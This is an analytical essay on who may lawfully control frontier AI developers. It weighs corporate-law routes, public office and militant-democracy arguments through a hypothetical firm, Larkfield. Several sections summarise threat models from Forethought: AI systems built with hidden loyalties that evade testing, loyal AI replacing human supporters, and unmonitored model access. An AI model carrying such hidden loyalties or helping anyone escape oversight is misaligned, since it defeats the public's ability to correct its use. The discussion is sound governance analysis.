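# Who May Control Frontier AI Development: Eligibility and Exclusion Rules

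## How control of a frontier AI developer changes hands by lawful means

A frontier AI developer is an organisation, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Whoever controls one decides what it builds, what it releases and what it keeps for its own use. Control may rest on votes, board seats, contracts or public office. It is rarely complete, because laws, the company's charter, its contracts and oversight bodies limit what the holder may do. "Constraint" refers to any of these limits.

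Control usually changes hands lawfully, as when investors buy shares, boards appoint chief executives or voters elect presidents. But the new holders often gain the power to loosen the constraints on them. A shareholder with enough votes to choose the directors will usually have enough to rewrite the charter, and an elected leader who dislikes a regulator may be free to dismiss the people who run it. This raises the question of whether the law should settle in advance who may control a frontier AI developer, and exclude some people, firms or states. Bank regulators similarly vet anyone who wants to own a bank, and some constitutions restrict which parties may govern.

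### The private route

Many AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in the US state of Delaware, as are most large American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or supervises those who do, and stockholders elect the board's members. The board normally appoints the chief executive, so whoever controls the board largely controls the company.

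A change of control is any transaction or appointment that moves control of a developer from one holder to another. An investor can gain control by buying voting shares from the people who hold them. Another company can absorb the developer in a merger, which needs the agreement of the board and usually of the stockholders. A sitting board can appoint someone to a vacant seat or to the chief executive's office without any shares changing hands. Founders can hold control from the start by giving themselves shares with extra votes. A public listing lets almost anyone buy shares, but it need not shift control. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, in the offering described in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Its seven founders kept 50.1% of the votes, and a trust can elect or remove most of the directors, according to The Korea Times' *What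 to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026).

A new majority holder's simplest step is to replace the directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove any director, or the whole board, without giving a reason. But if the board is staggered, meaning that only part of it is elected each year, stockholders must show cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of shares elects certain directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

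Amending the charter takes slightly more. The Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to adopt a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, and then the holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting stock to approve it. The amendment may change almost anything in the charter, including the company's purpose. But if it would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class votes separately and can block it. And if the charter requires a larger majority for some decision, only that same larger majority can delete the requirement. This is a form of entrenchment, which means making a rule impossible to repeal, or harder to repeal than an ordinary rule.

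Some developers are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. A new holder can end that status too. Delaware once required a two-thirds stockholder vote to adopt or drop the status, but it lowered the threshold to a simple majority in 2020, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*. A company can drop the status with very little public notice. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023, and the company dropped the status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which relays a CNBC report, did not appear until 2025.

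A company can also move its incorporation out of the state whose law protects the constraint. Vice Chancellor Fioravanti of the Delaware Court of Chancery describes one such plan in an opinion. A board proposed to convert a Delaware corporation into a Nevada one. The statute requires only a bare majority for this step, although the company's charter required two-thirds of the votes for any change to its terms. The chief executive held about 49% of the votes, so approval was almost certain under the lower threshold but not under the higher one. Whether a two-thirds clause also covers such a move depends on its wording.

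### The public route

Public office can give a person a large say over a developer they do not own. A president, a minister or the head of an agency may decide which foreign customers a developer can supply (export controls), what the state buys from it and on what conditions (procurement), and what it must do in a declared emergency. If the government owns shares in the developer, officials can vote them like any other stockholder. Statutes and courts limit each of these powers, which even together rarely amount to running the company. But if a developer depends on government licences and contracts, officials may decide much of what it builds and releases. Voters elect some of these officials, who appoint many of the others.

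The officeholder's options for weakening a constraint differ in how many other people have to agree. Repealing a statute takes a majority in the legislature, but the responsible officials can decline to enforce it without a vote, by bringing fewer cases or none. Dismissing a regulator used to be difficult in the United States because Congress had protected the members of many commissions against removal. The U.S. Supreme Court took away much of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

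The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, which has five members with seven-year terms. By statute, a president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025 without alleging any of these, saying that their service did not fit the administration's priorities. The Court held the statutory protection unconstitutional because a president must be free to remove officials who exercise executive power. It left open whether the same holds for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Congress could probably not protect the members of a commission that wrote rules for AI developers and took them to court either, since such a commission would closely resemble the Federal Trade Commission.

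Elected leaders elsewhere have removed checks on a far larger scale by similar means. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, discusses Venezuela and Hungary in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an AXRP podcast interview. On his account, such a leader typically fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and changes the law to centralise power. The process is so gradual that observers struggle to say when the old legal order ended.

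### One developer, both routes

Suppose a developer called Larkfield is a Delaware public benefit corporation with an ordinary board and one class of shares. Its charter states that its purpose is the safe development of AI and that no new model may leave the company until a safety committee approves it. Suppose also that a federal statute requires outside testing of every new model before release, and that a five-member commission enforces the statute.

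An investor who thinks the safety committee is a waste of time buys 51% of the shares from founders who want to retire. At a stockholders' meeting, the investor votes out the directors and elects new ones, who appoint a new chief executive. The new board declares it advisable to delete the public purpose and the committee from the charter. The investor's 51% is enough to pass the amendment, even though all the other stockholders object. No one has broken the law. The testing statute is still in force, and the investor has no lawful way to repeal it.

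In another scenario, Larkfield's founders keep the company, but a candidate who thinks the testing statute is a mistake wins the presidency. The new president dismisses the commissioners and nominates others, whom the Senate confirms. The commission stops bringing cases, and a year later a friendly Congress repeals the statute. The charter and the safety committee survive, because a president cannot amend a company's charter. But the president's officials can offer Larkfield a very large contract on condition that it supply models its committee has not approved, and they can delay its export licences. Larkfield may refuse, but it would then lose the business.

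In both cases, the newcomer has to win a majority only once, of shares in one case and electoral votes in the other, and that majority measures only support. The newcomer then replaces the people whose job was to object, and only afterwards changes the rule. By then, the people best placed to defend the rule owe their jobs to the person who wants to remove it.

The investor's route leaves the statute in place, and the president's route leaves the charter in place. Only the other route can remove each remaining constraint, so one person who held both positions, or two allies who held one each, could remove both.

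Better drafting would have helped Larkfield. If its charter had required a two-thirds vote to abolish the committee, the investor would have needed roughly another 16% of the shares. If a trust had owned a special class of shares with the right to elect four of the seven directors, the investor could not have removed those four without cause, and the board would not have proposed the amendment without their votes. The first term makes control more expensive. The second moves it to the trustees, so it matters a great deal who chooses them.

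### Three kinds of rule

A legislature or a company that worries about Larkfield's investor has three kinds of rule at its disposal.

An eligibility rule sets conditions that a person or body must meet before holding control. Delaware law allows a corporation's charter or bylaws to set qualifications for directors. Larkfield could therefore require its directors to have no financial stake in a competitor, and a candidate with such a stake could qualify by selling it.

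An exclusion rule bars a named or described class from holding control, regardless of what an individual member might show about itself. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contains a narrow one, which prohibits a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a public benefit corporation. This closes one path to control for such nonprofits, however well run or well intentioned they are.

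A conduct rule governs what the holder of control may do, whoever the holder is. One example is the duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and the stated public benefit. This duty binds both Larkfield's founders and the investor's new directors.

That duty is also weak. A director satisfies it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve that decision. Only stockholders can sue over it, not employees, customers or the general public, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. If one investor bought every share in Larkfield, only that investor could sue its directors for neglecting the public.

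The first two kinds of rule overlap, since an eligibility rule shuts out everyone who fails it. In practice, they differ in whether a person can do anything about being shut out. Where a rule is written matters at least as much as its kind. If Larkfield put its director qualifications in the charter without requiring a special majority to change them, the investor could delete them by the same vote that deleted the safety committee. If the qualifications were in a federal statute, the investor could not remove them, though a president with a friendly Congress could.

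### Why AI may make the problem harder

Any company or public office can come under the control of someone who would misuse it, but two things ordinarily limit the harm. That person needs the help of many people, some of whom will refuse, and a successor can usually repair the damage. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI would weaken the first limit and might remove the second.

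Even dictators have depended on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which gives those groups some power. Davidson cites Ghana, where widespread discontent led a military government to hand power to a more democratic one. Leaders who want more power must also offer justifications their supporters can accept, which limits how openly they can act. If AI systems could do the supporters' work, a leader would have fewer people to persuade.

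The point applies to companies as well. After the investor has replaced Larkfield's board, the company's engineers can still object, resign or refuse to build something. No charter term or statute gives them that role, so the investor could remove it without a vote by automating their jobs. Forethought expects something like this at real developers, where access to the strongest models may shrink to a handful of senior people once AI can do AI research.

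The report identifies three general risk factors:

- Institutions such as governments and armed forces may come to rely on AI systems that are loyal to a leader and not to the law.
- Someone may build AI systems with a hidden loyalty that testing fails to detect.
- A few people may have sole access to the most powerful capabilities, with nobody else able to match them.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the greatest danger comes from leaders of AI projects, heads of state and senior military officials. People reach all three positions through lawful procedures, and the two routes lead to the first two. Some early steps towards a dangerous concentration of power would also look ordinary. For example, a chief executive might ask for unmonitored access to a model, citing productivity, or a head of state might ask for it, citing national security.

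All three factors require AI far more capable than anything that existed when the report came out in April 2025, and the first two also require governments and armies to adopt it widely. The report predicts considerable pressure to make AI, especially military systems, follow the law and ethical norms. It says this pressure will probably not be enough, because leaders have reasons to want obedient systems and a crisis can rush decisions.

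Outsiders may also be slow to notice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers will use their most advanced systems inside the company first, and may never release some of them. Power could then build up without any regulator knowing. But the law may cover internal use. The paper examines more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and finds that the word "deploy" could in most cases include it.

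Forethought's remedies are mostly constraints on use, such as rules for how AI systems behave, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent parties. The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them. It answers that some need more than one party's consent (a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself), that removing others would antagonise powerful people, and that many leaders would seize an existing opportunity but would not create one. The first answer holds as long as different people control the company and the state. It does little if Larkfield's owner and the president are allies, since the two could rewrite the terms together.

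### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

Boards can dismiss bad chief executives, and voters can remove bad governments. Forethought fears that this remedy could fail against a ruler who had replaced human supporters with loyal AI systems. No one could then bring the ruler down by withdrawing their help, so the ruler might stay in power indefinitely. This is speculation about systems and institutions that do not yet exist in that form, but if it is even roughly right, giving the wrong party control of a frontier AI developer is a much worse mistake than choosing the wrong holder for another office.

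Someone who controls a frontier AI developer only briefly can still take actions that later controllers cannot reverse. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. It rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse, and five as almost impossible to reverse. The last group includes both the training and the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe or help build another model that could. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it, and no one yet knows how to prove to others that every copy is gone. Someone who controlled Larkfield for a single month could release such a model, and no later owner or president could recall it.

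Barnett counts the growing political influence of AI companies among the four reversible developments, which is in slight tension with Forethought's fear. The two works do not contradict each other, because Barnett considers lobbying and Forethought considers rule over a country. Even a reader who finds permanent rule far-fetched can accept that a brief period of control might do permanent damage.

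Barnett argues that there are no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how widely AI chips can spread before governments lose track of too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it. Governments may recognise a threshold only after they have crossed it, so the paper advises them to act early rather than wait for a clear signal.

Barnett writes about restraining AI development and does not consider who should be allowed to control a developer, but part of the paper's case for acting early also applies to that question. A rule about who may hold control has to be in place before an unsuitable holder arrives, because afterwards that holder may have the votes to block it. Barnett's case also relies on the early measures being light. The paper recommends measures such as tracking chips and making developers report what their models can do, which would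 leave companies free to keep building. Barring someone from ownership or public office, by contrast, burdens that person immediately on the basis of a prediction.

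## The case for excluding those who would remove the constraints

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict the political rights of those who would use them to abolish it. European scholars developed it in the 1930s, when fascist parties were winning seats in parliaments they intended to close. Like Larkfield's investor, those parties needed to win a majority only once to remove the constraints on them.

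### A majority that closes the door

In *Legality and Legitimacy* (1932), the German jurist Carl Schmitt argued that people have a reason to obey laws they voted against only if they have an equal chance of winning a majority later. Majority rule itself does not protect that chance. A party with 51% of the votes could outlaw the party with the other 49%, closing the legal route to power that it had just used. Anyone who thinks that law is simply whatever a majority passes would have to call this lawful. Schmitt went on to support the Nazi regime, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* calls the book a clear-sighted analysis of the breakdown of parliamentary government in Germany.

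Schmitt added that any government has three advantages over its opponents, even if it leaves them free to organise. It decides what vague terms such as "danger" and "public order" mean in a given case, its acts are presumed legal, and people must obey its orders at once, even if a court later overturns them. A president who dismissed the members of an AI commission would have the same advantages while those members went to court.

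Events soon proved Schmitt right. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. The act won the two-thirds majority the constitution required, though the police had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding. In July the cabinet used its new power to make the Nazi Party the only legal party.

Schmitt's career shows that a government can turn the same reasoning against its rivals. In July 1932 the German federal government deposed the government of Prussia, the largest German state, by emergency decree, and Schmitt defended the decree in court. *Legal Theory in the Collapse of Weimar* (Dyzenhaus, 1997) examines the case and calls the takeover a "coup".

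### The one decision a democracy cannot take back

George van den Bergh, a Dutch constitutional lawyer, argued for banning anti-democratic parties in his inaugural lecture at the University of Amsterdam in September 1936. *The Foundations of Militant Democracy* (Cliteur and Rijpkema, 2012) reconstructs his argument. Van den Bergh set aside parties that plan violence, since any state may defend itself against them. The hard case is a party that plans to end democracy legally, by winning elections and amending the constitution through the prescribed procedure. Most parties would change the constitution if they had the votes, so it is not obvious why the state should ban this one in particular.

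Van den Bergh once thought that a democracy should not defend itself against parties that want to abolish it. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held the same view, on the grounds that a democracy that does so stops being one. Van den Bergh changed his mind because of what he took to be democracy's distinctive strength. The people who make the decisions also live with the results, so they can revoke a decision that turns out badly. Abolishing democracy is the one decision they cannot revoke, because it destroys the means of revoking anything. A democracy can therefore treat every other political aim equally and still refuse this one.

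Others reached the same thought separately. The French jurist Milan Markovitch wrote in 1933 that every lawful reaction against a political system is permissible except one that would prevent further reactions. Rijpkema's *Militant Democracy beyond Loewenstein* also cites the Austrian judge Rudolf Thienel, who argues that a future majority can repeal a tax law but cannot vote to restore democracy once it has been abolished.

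Cliteur and Rijpkema reject the argument that a people may end its own self-government just as a person may end their own life. They argue that the comparison fails because the majority would be deciding for a minority that objects and for generations not yet born.

Van den Bergh also made a broader argument, that parties must accept certain inviolable moral and legal principles before they may compete. Rijpkema (2015), in *Weerbare democratie* (Dutch for "militant democracy"), prefers the argument from self-correction. That argument gives the state fewer grounds for banning a party, and so fewer opportunities for abuse.

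### Loewenstein and Popper

The German political scientist Karl Loewenstein, who had left Germany for the United States after the Nazis took power, named the doctrine in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937). He described fascism as a technique for gaining power, not an ideology. Fascist parties used free speech, public meetings and seats in parliament to discredit democratic government and make it unworkable, while taking care to stay within the law. Loewenstein answered that democracies suspend rights in wartime to survive, and that Europe's democracies were already under siege.

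The sequel, *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II* (Loewenstein, 1937), sorts the laws that European democracies had passed against extremists into 14 groups. Most are conduct rules, such as bans on political uniforms, private militias and incitement, but a few are exclusion rules. Under a Czechoslovak statute of 1933, the government could dissolve any party whose activity it judged likely to endanger the republic. The party's members then became ineligible for parliament or public office, although a high court had the last word on the ban. In April 1937, the Dutch parliament adopted a constitutional amendment, subject to a further vote, that would allow people to be barred from elected bodies if they advocated changing the form of government by unlawful means.

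The comparison with war is a weak justification. Cliteur and Rijpkema point out that a foreign army is outside the democracy it attacks, whereas a party that lawfully contests elections is part of it. They also quote a 1938 study in which Loewenstein, the doctrine's most famous advocate, defined "subversive" to exclude any movement that relied on the ballot alone. On that definition, he would not have applied the doctrine to someone who followed every rule, as Larkfield's investor did.

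An argument from emergency also gives little guidance on when the emergency is over. Loewenstein praised Estonia, whose president had held almost unlimited powers since 1934 under a one-party system, and expected democracy to return there soon. His second article ends by recommending a "disciplined" or even "authoritarian" democracy under liberal-minded men. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, considers Loewenstein's model a form of conservatism that can itself harm democracy.

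The philosopher Karl Popper gave the idea its best-known form in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His "paradox of tolerance" is that a society that tolerates everyone without limit will eventually lose its tolerance, because the intolerant will destroy it. People who quote the note often omit its conditions. Popper thought it very unwise to suppress intolerant ideas while argument could answer them and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to suppress them only if necessary, and he had in mind opponents who reject argument altogether and teach their followers to answer it with fists or pistols. An investor who publishes a long essay on why safety committees waste time is plainly willing to argue, so Popper's note would not justify excluding that person.

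### What the German constitution allows

West Germany wrote the doctrine into its constitution, the Basic Law, in 1949. Three of its provisions restrict the rights of people and groups who work against the constitutional order. Articles 18 and 21(2) refer to the "free democratic basic order", which in essence means human dignity, democracy and the rule of law.

| Provision | Whom it covers | Who decides | What follows |
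|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9(2) | Associations whose aims or activities break the criminal law, or oppose the constitutional order or international understanding | An interior minister, subject to review by the courts | A ban and dissolution |
| Article 18 | Anyone who abuses certain rights, including free expression, assembly, association and property, to fight the free democratic basic order | The Federal Constitutional Court | Forfeiture of those rights, to the extent the court decides |
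| Article 21(2) | Parties that seek to undermine or abolish that order, or to endanger the state's existence, judging by their aims or their supporters' behaviour | The Federal Constitutional Court | A ruling that the party is unconstitutional, and its dissolution |

Only the court can ban a party, although a minister can ban a club. Under the statute that governs the court, a person who forfeits rights under Article 18 may also lose the right to vote, stand for election and hold public office while the forfeiture lasts.

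Article 18 is the most relevant of the three provisions to private control because it mentions property. In principle, the owner of a German AI developer who used the company to fight the democratic order could forfeit constitutional protection for that ownership. But the article concerns people who are already abusing a right, so it would not stop someone from buying a developer because they were expected to misuse it. None of the three provisions covers an owner who is merely careless with dangerous technology.

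The modern form of the doctrine includes more than restrictions on political rights. Schupmann, a political theorist, also lists unamendable constitutional clauses and a constitutional court with final authority.

### Two modern justifications

Alexander Kirshner, an American political theorist, starts *A Theory of Militant Democracy* (2014) from the claim that even anti-democrats have a right to take part in politics. He concludes that the state may limit their participation only to stop them from violating other people's right to participate, and only as far as that requires. Even a justified ban on some citizens' participation makes a country less democratic while it lasts, and Kirshner wants governments to acknowledge this loss and keep it small.

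Rijpkema aims to protect democracy's process of self-correction, which depends on regular free elections, real competition between parties, and free speech. A party that threatens any of these is a legitimate target for a ban, though the state need not impose one. As a rule of thumb, Rijpkema would wait until the danger outweighs the harm to democracy that Kirshner says a ban causes. A ban is too early when a party has just formed, because opponents can still defeat it in debate, and too late to work when the party is about to win a majority, as the Islamic Salvation Front was in Algeria.

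Rijpkema also wants several levels of courts to hear each case, and prefers that an authority at some distance from politics bring it. Germany's procedure has neither feature, since a single court decides and the government or parliament makes the request.

The two theories can lead to different decisions. If a small party intimidates voters in one district but has no plan to end elections, Kirshner's theory would justify action to protect those voters, whereas Rijpkema's might not justify a ban until the threat reached the system as a whole. Rijpkema's theory could more easily justify banning a peaceful party with a published plan to abolish elections in ten years than Kirshner's could, because the party has not yet interfered with anyone's participation.

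### Dismantling by lawful steps

More recent cases make the task harder. In a 2013 article of the same name, the American constitutional lawyer David Landau coined the term "abusive constitutionalism" for using constitutional amendment or replacement to make a state significantly less democratic. *Autocratic Legalism* (2018), by the sociologist of law Kim Lane Scheppele, described a wider pattern in which elected leaders use their mandates to dismantle, by law, the constitutional systems they inherited. Both articles discuss Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010 and used them to write a new constitution.

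Leaders of this kind seldom declare themselves against democracy. They still hold elections and can often defend each change by pointing to a similar rule in a respectable democracy. The harm comes from the combination of changes, which may be visible only when most of them are in place. Landau concludes that party bans offer little protection, because it is hard to identify such a party as anti-democratic before it governs. A regulator who had to judge the future owner of an AI developer would face the same difficulty.

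### The argument applied to frontier AI

None of these authors wrote about AI developers, so the following extension of militant democracy should not be attributed to them.

1. A person who lawfully gains control of a frontier AI developer can lawfully remove constraints on it.
2. Without some of those constraints, the public could lose the ability to correct its decisions.
3. A democracy may close a lawful route to power to people who would use it to end that ability.
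4. Control of a frontier AI developer, whether by purchase or through public office, is such a route.
5. Courts or regulators can identify these people in advance on good evidence.
6. No milder measure would protect the public well enough.

Conclusion: the law may exclude these people from control of a frontier AI developer.

Premise 1 holds only for constraints the new holder has the power to remove, which included Larkfield's safety committee but not the testing statute. Premise 3 is van den Bergh's principle, so anyone who agrees with Kelsen will reject it and therefore the argument. Even for those who accept the principle, the argument shows only that an exclusion can be consistent with democracy, not that a particular exclusion is wise.

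### What the exclusion would protect

Premise 2 depends on which constraints matter. If they are those that protect elections, party competition and free speech, as in Rijpkema's theory, the argument has a firm basis but seldom applies to an AI developer. Abolishing Larkfield's safety committee, for instance, would not remove any of those protections. The rule would exclude only someone who intended to use the company's models against democratic institutions, for example by secretly building loyalty to one politician into systems intended for the army.

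A rule that excluded anyone who would remove the safety limits themselves would exclude far too many people. If Congress repealed the testing statute, a later Congress could pass it again, just as it could restore one of Thienel's taxes. Voters may reasonably disagree about whether outside testing is worth its cost, and a rule that kept one side out of office would decide the question for them. It would repeat the fault that Rijpkema finds in van den Bergh's broader argument, but it would protect a particular AI policy instead of the inviolable principles.

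The public's ability to change course is a better candidate, and it is the closest to van den Bergh's reasoning. It would cover whatever people need to notice a mistake and reverse it, such as reports on what a developer's models can do, access for independent testers, and regulators who can stop a release. If someone destroyed all of these and left elections alone, voters could still choose a government, but it might no longer be able to control the developer.

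80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns of lasting harm if AI deprives most people of political influence. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists ways in which one or a few actors could gain sole access to the best systems, from a slowly growing lead to a hack. Rules about who may lawfully own these systems would not prevent a hack.

But irreversible harm is different from losing the ability to correct decisions. A city that demolishes a medieval church cannot get it back, but its citizens can still vote out the council. Releasing a dangerous model could be vastly worse, and Barnett rates it almost impossible to reverse. Voters could still replace the government and change the law afterwards, unless the resulting catastrophe had destroyed the institutions that let them do so. However, they could not remove a ruler who had replaced human supporters with loyal AI systems.

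Militant democracy therefore gives a reason to exclude would-be rulers, but very little reason to exclude owners who are merely reckless. Reckless owners may still be unfit to control a frontier developer, for reasons closer to those for requiring a license to handle explosives.

### Is buying a company like seeking office?

Militant democracy applies in its usual form to a person who wants power over developers through the presidency, because that person is seeking public office. An investor is buying property, which differs from seeking office in ways that both strengthen and weaken the case for exclusion.

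Excluding an investor is in one way easier to justify than excluding a political candidate. Much of the harm in barring a candidate is that supporters lose their choice, but nobody loses a vote when an investor is barred from buying 51% of Larkfield. The founders may get a lower price, and the investor can still campaign against the testing statute or put the money elsewhere. But if the exclusion does so little harm, the state may not need militant democracy to justify it. Governments already vet the buyers of banks without claiming that those buyers threaten democracy.

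The analogy is weaker when it comes to what the newcomer would destroy. Van den Bergh valued democracy because the people who decide also live with the results. A company lacks that feature to begin with. Most of the people Larkfield's models affect had no vote in the company under its founders and have none under the investor, so the new owner may take other things from them but does not take away self-government within Larkfield.

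The self-correction worth protecting happens outside the company, in the legislature, courts and regulators that can overrule its owner. Buying the company threatens that self-correction if the developer's models would help the owner evade or capture those institutions, or if the owner's allies already run them. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some purchases. To decide whether it holds for a particular purchase, a court would have to examine what the developer's systems can do and who else holds power, and the answer could change within a year.

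### Evidence of intent

The early theorists had unusually good evidence of their opponents' intentions. Cliteur and Rijpkema quote a 1928 article in which Joseph Goebbels, later Hitler's propaganda minister, explained why the Nazis wanted seats in parliament: "We come as enemies!" Few people who want to buy an AI company will be so open about their intentions.

It is usually easy to prove that someone intends to remove a constraint, but this is a weak reason to exclude them because they may be right to remove it, as Larkfield's investor may have been about the safety committee. An intention to escape all future correction would be a much stronger reason, but it is also much easier to hide behind ordinary business reasons.

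The laws Loewenstein surveyed dealt with this difficulty by requiring very little proof. Most avoided defining a subversive organisation, and membership was generally enough even without proof that the member knew its aims. Under a similar standard for AI, a government could bar an investment fund because one of its partners had once belonged to a society that officials considered subversive.

A fairer standard would require evidence that someone has a definite plan to disable a particular check and the means to carry it out. A secret agreement to give one official sole access to a developer's models would be strong evidence, as would a record of dismissing auditors and concealing test results at another company. A speech against regulation would not be strong evidence. In line with Rijpkema's safeguards, a court would decide the case, and the government that stood to gain from the exclusion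 would not bring it.

Even a perfect test of intent would miss the opportunists whom Forethought describes. These owners have no plan when they make the purchase, so a court would find nothing. They form one later, when the models are more capable and they are already in charge. This makes Premise 5 the weakest part of the argument.

A regulator can examine a buyer before a sale closes, whereas a political party grows over years and somebody has to choose when to act against it. But if the developer's capabilities grow quickly, a buyer who looks harmless at closing may be dangerous soon afterwards, so a single check at the time of sale would not be enough. In an interview with Selcuk Gultasli, *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson warns that democratic institutions may struggle to keep up with innovation at machine speed.

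### When milder measures fail

Premise 6 follows from Kirshner's demand that intervention go no further than necessary. The two-thirds clause and the trust that would have protected Larkfield work against any buyer, and neither requires predicting what a buyer will do. Where such measures are available and effective, the case for excluding particular people fails.

The constraints are most likely to fail when the same people control the company and the state. Suppose Larkfield's investor is the president's business partner. A leaked agreement promises the president sole, unmonitored access to the company's strongest models, which could do much of the work of the security services. In return, the commission will stop enforcing the testing statute. The investor already has the votes to change the charter, including any two-thirds clause, and the president can replace the commissioners, so nobody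 with an independent interest in the constraints would be left to defend them.

All six premises could be true here. The agreement is evidence of a plan that would put the president's use of the models beyond the reach of regulators and, before long, perhaps of voters. A court order blocking the purchase would deprive the investor of a business opportunity but leave every citizen's political rights intact. Barring the president from the next election on the same evidence would be far more serious, because it would also overrule the people who wanted to vote for the president.

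## The case for open access with rules on conduct

The alternative to excluding people is to let anyone gain control of a frontier AI developer and regulate only what they do with it. The state could require Larkfield to test its models, publish the results and report accidents, and it could punish an owner who disobeyed, but it could not turn away a buyer or a candidate because officials expected that person to misbehave. No single author makes this whole case, which combines an argument about public office from democratic theory with an argument about buying shares from company law. Several recent proposals for governing AI also leave ownership largely open.

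### Kelsen's refusal

In 1932, the year before Hitler took power, Hans Kelsen wrote in "Verteidigung der Demokratie" ("Defence of Democracy") that democracy is the form of government that defends itself least, because it has to give even a movement that wants to destroy it the same chance as any other. But he held that a democracy that asserts itself against the will of the majority has already stopped being a democracy. He wrote that democrats should stay loyal to their flag on a sinking ship and hope that the idea of liberty would rise again. The Nazis later persecuted Kelsen, who was of Jewish origin, but he still held this view after 1945.

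*The Kelsenian Critique of Militant Democracy* (Baume and Ragazzoni, 2026) traces Kelsen's reasons to his theory of value. Kelsen thought that nobody can prove a political value to be absolutely right, and that nobody therefore has knowledge that would entitle them to impose their will on everyone else. On this view, a legal order that coerces people is justifiable only if it agrees with as many of them as possible, and simple majority rule comes closest to that. The majority may still be mistaken, so the minority must be free to argue and to become the majority. An exclusion rule conflicts with this first premise, because it requires somebody to know which aims are so wrong that voters may not choose them.

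In this report's terms, Kelsen accepted conduct rules and rejected exclusion rules. He thought the law should forbid any use of force but allow the peaceful expression of opinion, including anti-democratic opinion. He admitted that it can be hard to distinguish spreading an idea from preparing a coup, but said that democracy's survival depends on making that distinction.

Baume and Ragazzoni doubt that anyone can draw that line, since speech can do as much harm as action. This objection is weaker against rules for AI developers, because training a model, copying it and giving a customer access to it are plainly actions. A more serious objection is that Kelsen expected majorities to restrain themselves and seek compromises but didn't explain why they would. His contemporary Hermann Heller, a German constitutional lawyer, warned that relations between a majority and a minority could turn violent.

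Militant democrats can reply that equal political rights depend on reciprocity, as the legal philosopher Lars Vinx argues in *Democratic equality and militant democracy* (2020). On his account, people must treat others as political equals only if those others are willing to do the same, because otherwise someone who rejects equality could exploit their respect for it to enslave them. Someone who refuses to treat others as political equals therefore has no claim to equal political rights, and the state does not wrong them by withholding those rights.

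If Vinx is correct, Kelsen was wrong to think that exclusion always betrays democracy. But Vinx's argument justifies excluding only people who really have rejected equality, so it matters a great deal who decides whether someone has.

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, who accepts militant democracy, suggests that its critics could make a more practical argument, that ordinary politics will deal with almost every threat and no legal measure will stop the rest. Rijpkema's theory implies that there are cases in between, such as a party too popular to ignore but not yet close to a majority. Neither side can easily show how common these cases are, because nobody knows what a banned party would have done.

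### Deciding who is an enemy

Carlo Invernizzi Accetti and Ian Zuckerman are among the few recent theorists to side with Kelsen. Their *What's Wrong with Militant Democracy?* (2017) argues that any decision about who counts as an enemy of democracy is partly arbitrary. A democracy settles disputes by voting, but a vote on who may take part already assumes an answer to that question. Someone therefore has to decide without a democratic procedure, and no earlier rule fully determines the decision. Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman also fear that people in power would use the decision against their rivals. They accept that democracies may try to make themselves safer, but say the protective measures must not be more dangerous than the threat.

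Baume and Ragazzoni object that democratic procedures can draw such boundaries. They cite a February 2020 Swiss referendum in which voters extended the law against racism to discrimination based on sexual orientation. But that law punishes certain acts and leaves the offender free to vote and stand for office. The referendum shows that voters can agree on a conduct rule, which is consistent with Invernizzi Accetti and Zuckerman's argument.

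A better reply is to narrow the decision. Rijpkema's test covers only parties that threaten democracy's means of self-correction, not every enemy of democracy. Courts routinely apply standards that require judgment, such as whether a driver was careless. A narrow standard published in advance reduces arbitrariness but does not remove it. Nitzschner, in *Democratising militant democracy?*, welcomes attempts to give such interventions a secure democratic basis but is sceptical that they will succeed.

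None of these theorists wrote about AI developers, but a court might face two different questions at Larkfield. To exclude the investor, it would have to judge the investor's plans, what the company's models will be able to do, and how the investor's allies are likely to behave. To enforce the testing statute, it would have to find out whether Larkfield released a model without the required test. The second question is about something that has already happened, and there should be records of it.

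### Defending democracy without bans

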